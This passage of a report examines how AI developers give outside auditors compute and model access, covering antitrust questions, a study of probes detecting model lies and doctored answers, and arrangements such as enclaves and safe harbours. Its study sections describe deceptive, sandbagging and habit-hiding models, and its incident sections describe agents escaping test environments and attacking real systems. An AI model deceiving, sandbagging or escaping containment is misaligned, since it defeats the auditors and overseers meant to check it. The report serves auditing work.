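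A good audit raises a developer's reputation, but an auditor that publishes how the safeguards work helps rivals catch up, which makes a reputation for safety less valuable. This is the version of the game in which a developer gains more from opening to auditors when its rival does not. If developers do hoard their safety methods, they would welcome auditors who certify their results but resist those who explain their methods.

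Anthropic's terms with METR partly fit that prediction, since they protect Anthropic's architecture and training details while letting METR publish its conclusions. But fear of giving away capabilities would produce the same terms. The 2025 cross-tests count against hoarding, because each company gave its closest competitor a list of faults to fix. OpenAI used Anthropic's findings to confirm its research priorities. Hoarding may influence some decisions, but nobody has shown that it led a developer to refuse an auditor.

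### Antitrust law as an obstacle or an excuse

Developers that want to agree on giving auditors more access have to consider antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, outright and judge most others by weighing their benefits against their harm.

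Felstead believes the mere possibility of an investigation deters cautious companies, and suggests this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models. Ordinary secrecy explains that choice equally well, because a developer would be especially reluctant to let a rival examine an unreleased model.

The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do.

| Arrangement | Agreement between rivals? | Likely position in US law |
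|---|---|---|
| One developer lends to an auditor | No | Little reason for concern |
| Rivals share threats and weaknesses | Yes | Probably lawful if they leave out prices, costs and business plans |
| Rivals test each other's models | Yes | Probably lawful if the testing is narrow and serves safety |
| Rivals agree to delay models until auditors have finished | Yes | Open to attack as an agreement to limit output |

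The second row follows guidance on cyber threats that the US antitrust agencies issued in 2014. The existing protections for the last row are incomplete. A statute shields joint research from the harshest treatment and limits damages, but it expressly excludes agreements to restrict output. The agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024.

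Amodei proposed in his essay that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and said that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The response was mostly hostile. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted protection from new competitors, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made a similar complaint. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Lawmakers also worried that a waiver would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

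Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects statements from several officials who thought an antitrust exemption unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit genuine work on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who runs it now, said any leading developer with a concern "would get a meeting". The department can also review a proposed collaboration in advance and say whether it would object.

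Mediafax's *Sam Altman se alătură șefului Anthropic și cere un ritm mai lent* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that companies need not wait for an exemption or a law before giving the public reason to trust them. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so.

Four consumers then filed a class action on 18 September, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's decision not to wait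 as proof of intent. They want triple damages, but they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

The lawsuit shows that the legal obstacle to a joint slowdown is real. Officials can promise not to prosecute, but they cannot stop private plaintiffs from suing, and the plaintiffs in this case have used a company's caution about the law as evidence against it. Executives may now say less in public about matching a rival's safety measures. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether agreed slowdowns needed special protection.

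Antitrust law is a poor excuse for refusing to share compute or model access with auditors. A developer that gives METR access makes an agreement with a nonprofit, not a competitor. Matching a rival's pledge is also generally lawful if each company decides for itself. Amodei's essay included embedded evaluators in the step that Anthropic could take alone, and raised legal difficulties only for the later step of coordination.

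Auditors come closer to the limits of antitrust law when they work for several developers at once. If METR told one company when another planned to release a model, it could be passing on information that competitors may not exchange. Rules that stop evaluators from sharing information between companies therefore protect developers from antitrust claims as well as leaks. Developers would also run an antitrust risk if they agreed with each other to limit auditors' access, since each could otherwise compete for customers' trust by offering more.

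## How far compute can stand in for model access

Developers are more willing to give auditors tokens than access to a model's internals, because the internals can reveal secrets. If extra queries could make up for not seeing the internals, developers could keep their secrets and auditors could get equally good results. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured when this substitution works, and found that it depends mostly on what the auditor wants to know.

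### Measuring an exchange rate

The researchers used a small neural network, called a probe, as a stand-in for the auditor. A probe takes in whatever the auditor may see and returns a verdict. They varied three resources:

- access, from the model's answer alone, through the numerical scores behind it, to its internal layers, starting with the one nearest the output;
- data, meaning the number of queries;
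- compute, meaning the number of adjustable values (parameters) in the probe.

The researchers trained a probe for every combination of access level, number of queries and probe size, ran each combination 64 times with different random draws, and scored the results on held-out cases. Let *Q(a, n, c)* be the best score with access *a*, *n* queries and probe size *c*. Combinations with the same *Q* form a curve of equal audit quality. Suppose a curve passes through "one internal layer, 100 queries" and "no internal layer, 1,000 queries". Access to the layer is then worth a tenfold increase in queries, and that ratio is the exchange rate. If no combination without internal access lies on the curve, extra queries cannot make up for the missing layer, at least within the range tested.

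Drawing these curves requires full access to the model and knowledge of the right answers. An auditor of a closed model has neither, and would have to assume that an exchange rate measured on other models also holds for this one.

### Fairness gaps

The first audit estimated how differently a model treats two groups of people. The fairness gap is the difference between the groups' average predictions:

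*gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2 |*

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers on artificial data. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Access matters little here because the answers contain everything an auditor needs, and collecting more of them gives any precision the auditor wants. If the auditor sends *n* queries, half for each group, and compares the two shares of "yes" answers, the standard error of the difference is at most 1/√*n*, or 0.10 with 100 queries and 0.01 with 10,000.

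### Manipulated answers

That calculation assumes that the developer reports the model's real answers. In the second audit, a dishonest developer received a query about one input and returned the model's answer to another. The researchers made the cheating hard to spot by choosing a similar input on which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.50.

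Probes that saw only the yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, whether they had one query per model or 1,400, and whether they had 500 parameters or 100,000. A bare "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it. Access to the score behind the answer added 0.08 on average. The last internal layer added a further 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The resulting average of about 0.69 includes settings with very few queries. More data hardly helped beyond about 100 queries per model.

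The result depends on how careful the cheater is. When the researchers chose the substitute input by similarity alone, the model's confidence on it was usually low, and the score behind the answer was enough to detect the substitution almost perfectly.

A developer can doctor the answers it gives an auditor, so a fairness audit that relies on outputs is open to fraud however many queries it uses. If the model is already on sale, an auditor could reduce this risk by buying access anonymously, so that the developer cannot tell the auditor from a customer.

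### Lies by language models

The third audit used four language models whose weights anyone can download: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are billions of parameters). The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection. In each one, a user asks whether a simple statement, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to be truthful or to deceive. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. The table gives the largest probe's AUROC, averaged over the four models.

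| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also one internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

On average, 3,000 transcripts without any internal layers scored slightly lower (0.90) than 100 transcripts with one (0.92), so thirty times more data did not quite make up for the missing layer. Even the 0.90 result required word probabilities, which many developers withhold. Almost all the benefit of internal access came from the first layer, and using a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

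The results behind the average differ widely between models. Without internals, it took about ten times as many transcripts on Mistral, and thirty times as many on Gemma, to match the score from 100 transcripts with one layer. On Gemma, that score was 0.93. On Llama and Qwen, no amount of data in the study was enough. On Qwen, 3,000 transcripts without internals scored 0.88, against 0.98 for 100 with one layer. Outsiders could not know in advance which of these models a new closed model would resemble.

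### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

The researchers then tested the same probes, without retraining, on three kinds of lies that were not in their training data. In the first, a model denied knowing the answer to a question from a user who had stated a harmful purpose. In the second, it picked the wrong option in a multiple-choice question for the same reason. In the third, it lied about its own character.

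With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original kind of lie to 0.67 on new kinds. The Llama and Mistral probes did no better than chance on wrong multiple-choice answers, at 0.49 and 0.47, though the Llama probe still scored 0.81 on false self-descriptions. Training on more transcripts of the original kind lowered the average AUROC of probes with internal access on the new kinds by 0.015 to 0.028. Goyal and colleagues suggest that such probes learn details specific to one kind of lie, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive.

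An auditor rarely knows beforehand how a new model will lie. A probe that scores 0.99 on the auditor's own examples could miss most of the lies that matter, and running more queries or probing deeper layers would not reveal the problem. Examples of the model's actual misbehaviour, such as the records that OpenAI promised Apollo Research, may help more than either.

### What the study counts as compute

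Most auditors could pay for the study's "compute" themselves, so developers do not need to lend it. Training one probe for the lie audit took about 23 seconds on a single graphics chip, and training all 71,680 took 458 chip-hours, which would cost less than $1,400 at $3 an hour. The study's "data" is more like a loan of tokens than its "compute" is.

Supplying the internals was also cheap. Reading them out for all 20,798 transcripts in the main lie tests took 2.4 chip-hours, or about $15 at the $6 an hour assumed in the earlier lending example.

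Other limits affect how far the results generalise. The fairness and manipulation audits used tiny classifiers with five inputs. The lie audit covered one task on open-weight models and used benchmark transcripts instead of transcripts from real use. The scores are lower bounds, since a better method might get more from the same resources. For familiar lies, such a method would mostly help auditors without access to model internals, because those with access already score close to 1. By 3,000 transcripts, the researchers had used every training statement available for each model, so larger samples only repeated the same statements. More varied data might have narrowed the gap further.

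### Audits that run on tokens

Tests of what a model can do are usually agent runs, and their results can depend heavily on how many tokens the model may use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the token limits that evaluators typically use with much larger ones. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, though the test used only twelve of them. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. Larger limits added only 0.3 points on a medical test and on a software test whose usual limit was already 16 million tokens. A small limit therefore leads evaluators to underestimate a model substantially on some tasks, as in the hacking tests, and barely at all on others.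 Even with a larger limit, the auditor still needs a helpful-only version of the model.

Agents can also look for tendencies that a model conceals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 habits, such as a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and to avoid confessing it. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the habit in 35.5 per cent of attempts. When a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for it, the investigator succeeded in 52 to 58 per cent, more than with any tool that read the models' internals.

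This is evidence that extra queries, if used well, can replace internal access. But the prompts relied on ways of querying that a plain chat window does not offer, such as writing the opening words of the model's reply. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool of either kind improved on plain chat by more than about 2 percentage points.

In one study, extra effort did little to expose sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team built five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify those two. After 160 person-hours of prompting, reading transcripts and probing internals, the second team had judged one of the five models correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune, it judged two correctly.

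Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It also raised the scores of some honest models, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. But for an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, measuring its full ability matters more than proving sandbagging. Real sandbagging may be harder to remove than the simple version that the first team trained into its models.

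### Three proposed levels of access

Developers and auditors could negotiate more easily if access came in standard packages. Charnock and colleagues proposed three in January 2026, each adding to the one before, and matched them to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries to checkpoints and helpful-only versions, raw chain of thought, filters on or off | Word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, fine-tuning on the auditor's data | Activations, gradients, control over the training rule, the filters themselves |
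| Information | Standing instructions, topics in the training data, performance of safeguards | How the developer ran its own tests | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

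Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer Level 2 access safely. They wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access to a closed model. OpenAI's November agreement with Goodfire has since changed that.

They also argue that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour and is very hard to find from outputs, even with the full training data. They accept that access to word probabilities can partly make up for a short schedule. Measurements by Goyal and colleagues support their argument for concealed behaviour but not for fairness gaps, where queries replaced access almost completely.

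The lie audit also suggests a package between Levels 2 and 3. One internal layer gave nearly all the benefit, and the probe used only that layer's average over the whole reply, compressed to 256 numbers. A developer could share those numbers without sharing gradients, weights or the other layers. The auditor would have to trust the developer to compute them honestly, and the numbers would still help a rival somewhat if they leaked.

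### Where the trade is fair

Whether extra queries or tokens can replace access depends mainly on whether the answers themselves contain what the auditor wants to know.

| Audit question | Can extra queries or tokens replace access? |
|---|---|
| Does the model treat groups differently on average? | Yes, if the developer reports real answers |
| What can the model do? | Largely, once the auditor has a version that does not refuse |
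| Does it tell lies of a known kind? | Partly, at a rate that varies from model to model |
| Does it have hidden habits? | Sometimes, but not for the best-concealed ones |
| Is the developer reporting the model's real answers? | No |
| Is the model holding back its abilities? | No, the auditor needs to fine-tune it |

Where compute can stand in for access to a model's internals, developers can afford to give auditors a lot of it. In the earlier example, the risk of a leak cost the developer $500,000. If keeping the internals closed halved that risk, the $250,000 saved would pay for about 109 billion tokens at $2.30 per million, enough for more than a hundred runs of a billion tokens each.

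The same offer would give the auditor plenty of compute but no way to answer the other questions. An auditor who suspects sandbagging would do better to ask to fine-tune the model on a few examples, and one looking for lies could ask for a compressed summary of a single layer. Both would take very little compute.

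## Voluntary arrangements that make lending easier

Developers can adopt arrangements that make lending cheaper or safer without any law requiring it. They have tried some of these, and others exist only as proposals. Most lower a particular cost in the lending condition, under which a developer gains by lending when

*B > h·v + s·w + p·L + q·D + E*

The costs on the right are compute, staff time, the risk of a leak, the risk of a damaging finding, and the ownership premium. In the example audit, the risk of a damaging finding made up $2 million of the $2.9 million total. An arrangement that saves only compute or paperwork will therefore not persuade a developer who mainly fears a damaging finding.

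### Credits for researchers

A credit programme gives researchers free use of a developer's public models up to a fixed sum. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes grants of up to $1,000 in API credits, which last 12 months and work with any publicly available model. Researchers at universities and other research organisations can apply, as can nonprofits that do research. OpenAI is especially interested in applicants with little money or institutional support. The typical sum has barely changed for years. An older forum post, *AI labs can boost external safety research*, reported that Anthropic was giving some researchers about $1,000 and occasionally more.

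At $2.30 per million tokens, $69 would let a researcher ask 30,000 questions of about 1,000 tokens each, enough to catch an answer that a model gives once in 10,000 tries. But $1,000 would pay for only six typical runs of the British institute's test in which GPT-6.2 Astra attacks a simulated network. Grants of this size suit studies of a model's answers much better than tests of agents.

These programmes are cheap to run because they need little staff time. In the earlier example, a special arrangement for a university researcher took 40 staff hours, which cost far more than the tokens. If a standard form cuts that to one hour, a $1,000 grant costs the developer at most $1,500. The models are already on sale, so the grant adds almost no risk of a leak.

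Developers also give much larger sums to people who use models for other research. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) announced free access for 100,000 academics. The programme is part of a $250 million initiative and was to start with 10,000 users, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). Even if all $250 million went to those 100,000 academics, each would get $2,500. The programme is meant for science and does not supply some things auditors need, such as unreleased models and versions without refusal training.

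The main weakness of credits is that evaluators come to depend on them. METR cannot accept donations even from AI companies' employees, yet it relies on the companies' free tokens. At the rate its team used tokens in the Hugging Face investigation, three people would use $1.3 million worth in 20 working days. A developer that withdrew its free tokens could hurt METR as badly as a funder that withdrew a grant.

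Auditors using lent tokens are also limited to the lender's own models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading in the Hugging Face investigation, was one of the models that had escaped the test. The Indian Express reported that METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous" and said the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. A developer could reduce both problems by giving an independent body fixed-term credits, or cash to spend on any company's models, and letting that body choose the recipients.

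### Parity with the developer's own staff

A parity rule ties outsiders' access to insiders' access. In one version, once ten employees can use a model, at least one outside evaluator can use it too. Evaluators would no longer have to wait for a release that might come months later or never. The developer would save staff time because nobody would have to negotiate access for each model.

The rule adds little risk when many people already use a model. If everyone with access is equally likely to leak a secret, adding one person to a group of ten raises the risk by about a tenth, and adding one to a group of a thousand raises it by about a thousandth. The threshold of ten exempts the most closely held projects.

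No developer appears to have adopted a numerical rule. The closest proposal is in an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum, which asks that outside auditors get the same access to systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments. Anthropic's terms for METR come close to this, but OpenAI's first agreements do not. In the case of OpenAI, thezvi hopes the company will build on those agreements to provide the access Altman promised.

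A developer could get around a ten-employee rule by restricting a model to nine people. It could also run thousands of AI agents on a model that few employees use. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access to the main model, so the rule would not have given METR access to it. The rule would have to count AI agents and past users to work after an incident.

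### Testing without handing over secrets

Some arrangements let evaluators work with a model while it stays on the developer's servers. In the simplest, the evaluator writes a program, and the developer runs it and returns only the results. This works for fine-tuning a closed model or extracting a compressed summary of one internal layer. However, the developer can read the program, and the evaluator has to trust that the developer ran it unchanged.

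A developer can protect material by letting evaluators read it only in a secure room. METR and Redwood, for example, could read the Hugging Face logs only in OpenAI's offices. This arrangement stops evaluators from copying files, but they still remember what they read. It also takes up evaluators' time, since they have to do all their reading during the visit.

Privacy-preserving computation aims to hide the model from the auditor and the tests from the developer. One way to do this uses a secure enclave, a part of a processor that keeps data encrypted even from the owner of the machine:

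1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that runs the tests and releases only the scores.
2. The enclave loads the program and produces a fingerprint of it, signed with a key that the chip's manufacturer built in.
3. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches the program they agreed on.
4. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the tests, each encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
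5. The enclave runs the tests, releases the scores and erases the rest.

This lowers the risk of a leak. If it cut the chance in the example from 0.1 to 0.02 per cent, the developer would save $400,000. It may also make the audit more useful, because evaluators could safely use their best questions. If the developer also fingerprinted the weights, evaluators could check that customers were getting the model they had tested.

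Limiting what can leak from an enclave also limits what the evaluator learns. A score on 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible values, so it carries at most about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,001). A rival could learn almost nothing about the model's design from that, but the evaluator also can't read the model's reasoning, find out why it failed or follow up on anything odd. Enclaves therefore suit fixed tests with known answers, and would have been of little use in the Hugging Face investigation.

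Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to extract data from enclaves. Homomorphic encryption, which does arithmetic on data without decrypting it, removes the need for a trusted chip but is far too slow for large models. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy tools, ran a small enclave trial with Anthropic and the British institute, using harmless stand-ins for a secret model and secret tests. The trial was far less demanding than a days-long agent test on a developer's best model.

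### Safe harbours for uninvited testers

Researchers can test a public model without an invitation, but they risk losing their accounts or being sued, because terms of service often forbid the attacks that a safety test requires. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue over good-faith research that followed the usual rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend the researchers' accounts. Independent reviewers or an appeals process would help decide who qualified for the technical safe harbour.

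Several developers already had legal promises of this kind, mostly written for ordinary software flaws. After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its promise to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. Developers have been slower to give the technical promise, and in 2026 they were still lifting filters for one organisation at a time.

Under a safe harbour, the developer does not have to lend compute, because researchers pay as customers, and its staff do not have to vet each project. But a safe harbour does not reduce the developer's fear of bad findings, because it protects researchers whose reports the developer cannot redact. It also covers only models that the developer sells.

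A company can give up its own right to sue, but it cannot bind prosecutors or other companies. In 2022, the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. It is less clear whether that policy covers someone who provokes a model into biased or dangerous answers.

Requiring auditors to register first can also defeat part of the purpose, because they lose the protection that anonymous access gives against doctored answers. Letting researchers appeal after a suspension avoids this problem, because they would identify themselves only if the developer blocked them.

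### A right to leave silently

In METR's exercise with four developers, each company could withdraw without the public knowing it had taken part. This right lowers the cost of a damaging finding more than any other arrangement here, because a company that sees what the evaluators have found can withdraw and avoid most of the $2 million in the example.

Letting companies leave an audit without telling readers harms the public. Suppose each invited company has a one-in-five chance of having a serious problem, and every company with one leaves. The published report will then include no serious problems, however many there were, and readers will not know that any company left.

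In 2026, the four companies kept participating even though METR concluded that their internal agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue operations. But staying was less embarrassing because METR was reluctant to compare them.

An evaluator could recover some of the lost information by publishing how many companies withdrew, but not their names. It could also require companies to decide whether to withdraw before they see any findings. Repeating the exercise would help too, because people would notice if a company from the first round was missing from the second. However, this might lead a cautious company to refuse to join the first.

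### Access by default

People tend to keep whatever arrangement is already in place, as the car insurance experiments showed. Retirement savings are a stronger example. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported in 2001 that when an American company began to enrol new employees automatically, 86 per cent took part in its savings plan, compared with 49 per cent of similar employees who had been hired earlier and had to sign up.

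A developer could make evaluators' access the default in the same way. Evaluators would get an account for every new model on the same day as employees, and an executive who wanted to refuse would have to give the board written reasons. This would save the staff time spent on each negotiation. It might also lower the ownership premium, since no team would come to regard the evaluators' share as its own.

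Anthropic and OpenAI have already chosen opposite defaults for conversations with outside evaluators. Anthropic shares information with METR unless it decides to withhold something, whereas Apollo can talk only to people OpenAI has approved. The two companies' terms also differ in many other ways, so nobody can say how much the defaults themselves affect what evaluators learn.

Defaults work best on people who don't care much about the outcome. A legal department that fears a lawsuit cares a great deal and will change the default, which it can do because the developer writes the rule.

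### Save More Tomorrow

Another behavioural design asks people to give up something they do not yet have. Richard Thaler, who named the endowment effect, and Shlomo Benartzi used this idea to help employees save for retirement. Their paper *Save More Tomorrow* (2004) describes a trial at a manufacturing company with 315 eligible employees. A financial adviser met 286 of them and suggested that most save more immediately, which 79 agreed to do. The adviser offered the other 207 a different plan:

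- They agreed to save more about three months before their next pay rise.
- Their savings rate went up by three percentage points with each rise. The rises were slightly larger than that, so take-home pay did not fall.
- The increases continued automatically up to a ceiling.
- They could leave the plan at any time.

Of the 207, 162 (78 per cent) joined. Four-fifths of those who joined were still in the plan after the fourth pay rise, and most of those who left stopped further increases without cutting their savings.

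| Group | Savings rate at the start | After 1st rise | After 2nd | After 3rd | After 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the plan (162) | 3.5% | 6.5% | 9.4% | 11.6% | 13.6% |
| Saved more immediately (79) | 4.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% | 8.7% | 8.8% |
| Declined both (45) | 6.1% | 6.3% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 5.9% |

The people in the plan started with the lowest savings rate and ended with the highest. Employees chose their own group, so the plan may not have caused the whole difference. Far fewer joined at a later company that advertised the plan by letter, so the personal meeting probably mattered.

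The plan deals with loss aversion by taking money only from an increase, and with inertia by making the increases automatic. A compute pledge could copy both features. A developer that has *H* chip-hours in one quarter and expects *H′* in the next would pledge a fraction *f* of the growth, so auditors would get *f·(H′ − H)*. If capacity grows from 100 million chip-hours to 150 million and *f* is 0.2 per cent, auditors get 100,000 chip-hours, enough for two audits of the size in the example. The other teams together still have 49.9 million more than before.

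The comparison with savings is imperfect because the employees were saving for their own old age, whereas a developer would be giving compute to outsiders who may publish bad news about it. A pledge can remove the sense of loss, which affects *E*, but *E* was at most $385,000 in the example, and a pledge does not change the cost of leaks or findings.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

The best-known compute pledge in the industry was for OpenAI's own staff. In July 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, over four years. By May 2024 the team's two leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved it.

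Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it received far less compute than promised, through the ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, according to *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev.

One of Fortune's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The team therefore had no clear point at which it could say that OpenAI had broken its promise.

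The promise also differed from Save More Tomorrow in the ways that probably mattered most:

| Feature | Save More Tomorrow | OpenAI's 2023 promise |
|---|---|---|
| Where the resource came from | Future pay rises | Compute already secured, which other teams also wanted |
| Effect of growth | Savings grew with each rise | The amount was fixed in 2023 |
| Who carried it out | Payroll, automatically | Managers, in a quarterly budget |
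| How people could check | A line on the payslip | No agreed measure |

If OpenAI's compute had tripled annually, a fixed allocation equal to 5 per cent of its 2023 compute would have been less than 0.2 per cent of its total by the fourth year.

Attachment to compute is only one possible reason for the shortfall. OpenAI's products were growing quickly, so a chip-hour may have become more valuable for other uses after the company made the promise. A pledge to auditors could fall short for the same reason, and auditors would have even less influence over a quarterly budget than an internal team led by a co-founder. A pledge to outsiders would need a stated unit, a delivery date and a published record of what they received. OpenAI's November promises of compute to Apollo and Transluce lack a fixed amount too.

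### Access after incidents

On 28 July 2026, METR proposed that developers log incidents in which AI agents act against their users' intentions, and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them. METR had by then documented 44 such incidents at major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. On 29 July, METR agreed terms with OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation.

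| What METR's proposal asks for | What OpenAI allowed |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved, to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or the test environments | 1,196 transcripts that a search had picked out |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, since the scope excluded how training had caused the attack |
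| Ideally, retraining without parts of the data, to find the cause | Nothing |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI fully met only the request for interviews. Retraining is also one of the few evaluator requests that could use a lot of compute, so a developer short of chips would have an ordinary reason to refuse it.

A developer that agreed to such terms in advance would save staff time in a crisis. It might also find them easier to accept before it knew whether the next incident would be its own or a rival's. However, it would have to keep its promise when it had most to fear from a damaging finding and was already facing lawsuits and attention from lawmakers. The developer would also decide which incidents counted as serious, unless the agreement defined the term.

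These arrangements have been tested at least once more, when Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had left supposedly sealed test environments and got into outside organisations' real systems. METR was investigating that incident too, according to Tom's Guide.

### Regular assessments

With assessments on a fixed schedule, neither side has to start again each time. If 150 of the 200 staff hours in the example went into setting up access, and the developer had to do that only once, four assessments would take 350 hours instead of 800. A regular assessment also doesn't delay a launch, and a company that admits evaluators every year doesn't look as if it has something to hide when they arrive.

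METR (2025) set out a new line of work aimed at regular, comprehensive assessments of the AI industry, and estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. It tentatively planned to repeat its four-company exercise in late 2026. It already reviews Anthropic's risk reports fairly regularly, having done so in October 2025 and in March, May, October and November 2026.

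On 14 October, METR also proposed terms for this work. It asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about access limits and redactions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Disclosing redactions lets a developer protect its secrets while readers learn that something is missing.

Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was a hard test of this approach. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it said it could not clearly describe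 some redactions without revealing the secrets. Readers therefore knew how much they were taking on trust, but they could not check the reasoning.

Standard terms would help developers other than Anthropic start lending access. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits, from a system audit of limited length to continuous checking that would work even if the company were deceptive. A developer could agree to a named level and skip months of bargaining. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests building each assessment around the developer's own safety claims, which evaluators then try to confirm or disprove. An evaluator who is checking whether a monitor catches sabotage needs the monitor and its records but not the model's architecture, so less can leak. However, a developer can avoid a test by not making the claim.

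### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Cost it lowers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Research credits | Staff time | Running for years, at about $1,000 a grant |
| Parity rule | Staff time | No numerical rule in use; METR's access at Anthropic comes closest |
| Evaluator's code on the developer's servers | Leak | Technically simple, but relies on the developer's honesty |
| Secure room | Leak | Used for the Hugging Face logs; short of time |
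| Secure enclave | Leak | Small trial with harmless stand-ins |
| Safe harbour | Staff time | Legal promise partly adopted, technical promise mostly case by case |
| Silent exit | Damaging finding | Four companies stayed; withdrawals would be invisible |
| Access by default | Staff time, ownership premium | Strong for retirement savings, untested for compute |
| Pledge of future compute | Ownership premium | Worked for savings; OpenAI's 20 per cent promise reportedly failed |
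| Agreed access after incidents | Staff time | OpenAI granted a small part of what METR proposed |
| Regular assessments | Staff time, launch delay | A series of reviews at Anthropic, one round with four companies |
| Disclosed redactions | Leak | Used in November 2026; most of the key evidence stayed hidden |

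## Legal duties and shared funding

A developer that lends voluntarily will stop when it no longer gains from lending. A legal duty changes this by making refusal costly. If a developer that refuses runs a chance *u* of a fine *F*, it gains by lending when

*B + u·F > h·v + s·w + p·L + q·D + E*

Suppose the developer values the example audit at $500,000. The audit costs $2.9 million, so the developer would refuse it if free to choose. The European Union can fine makers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of annual revenue, which would have been about $390 million for OpenAI in 2025. A 1 per cent chance of that fine adds $3.9 million to the value of agreeing to the audit, enough to reverse the decision. If the duty binds every developer, a closed one also loses its advantage over an open one.

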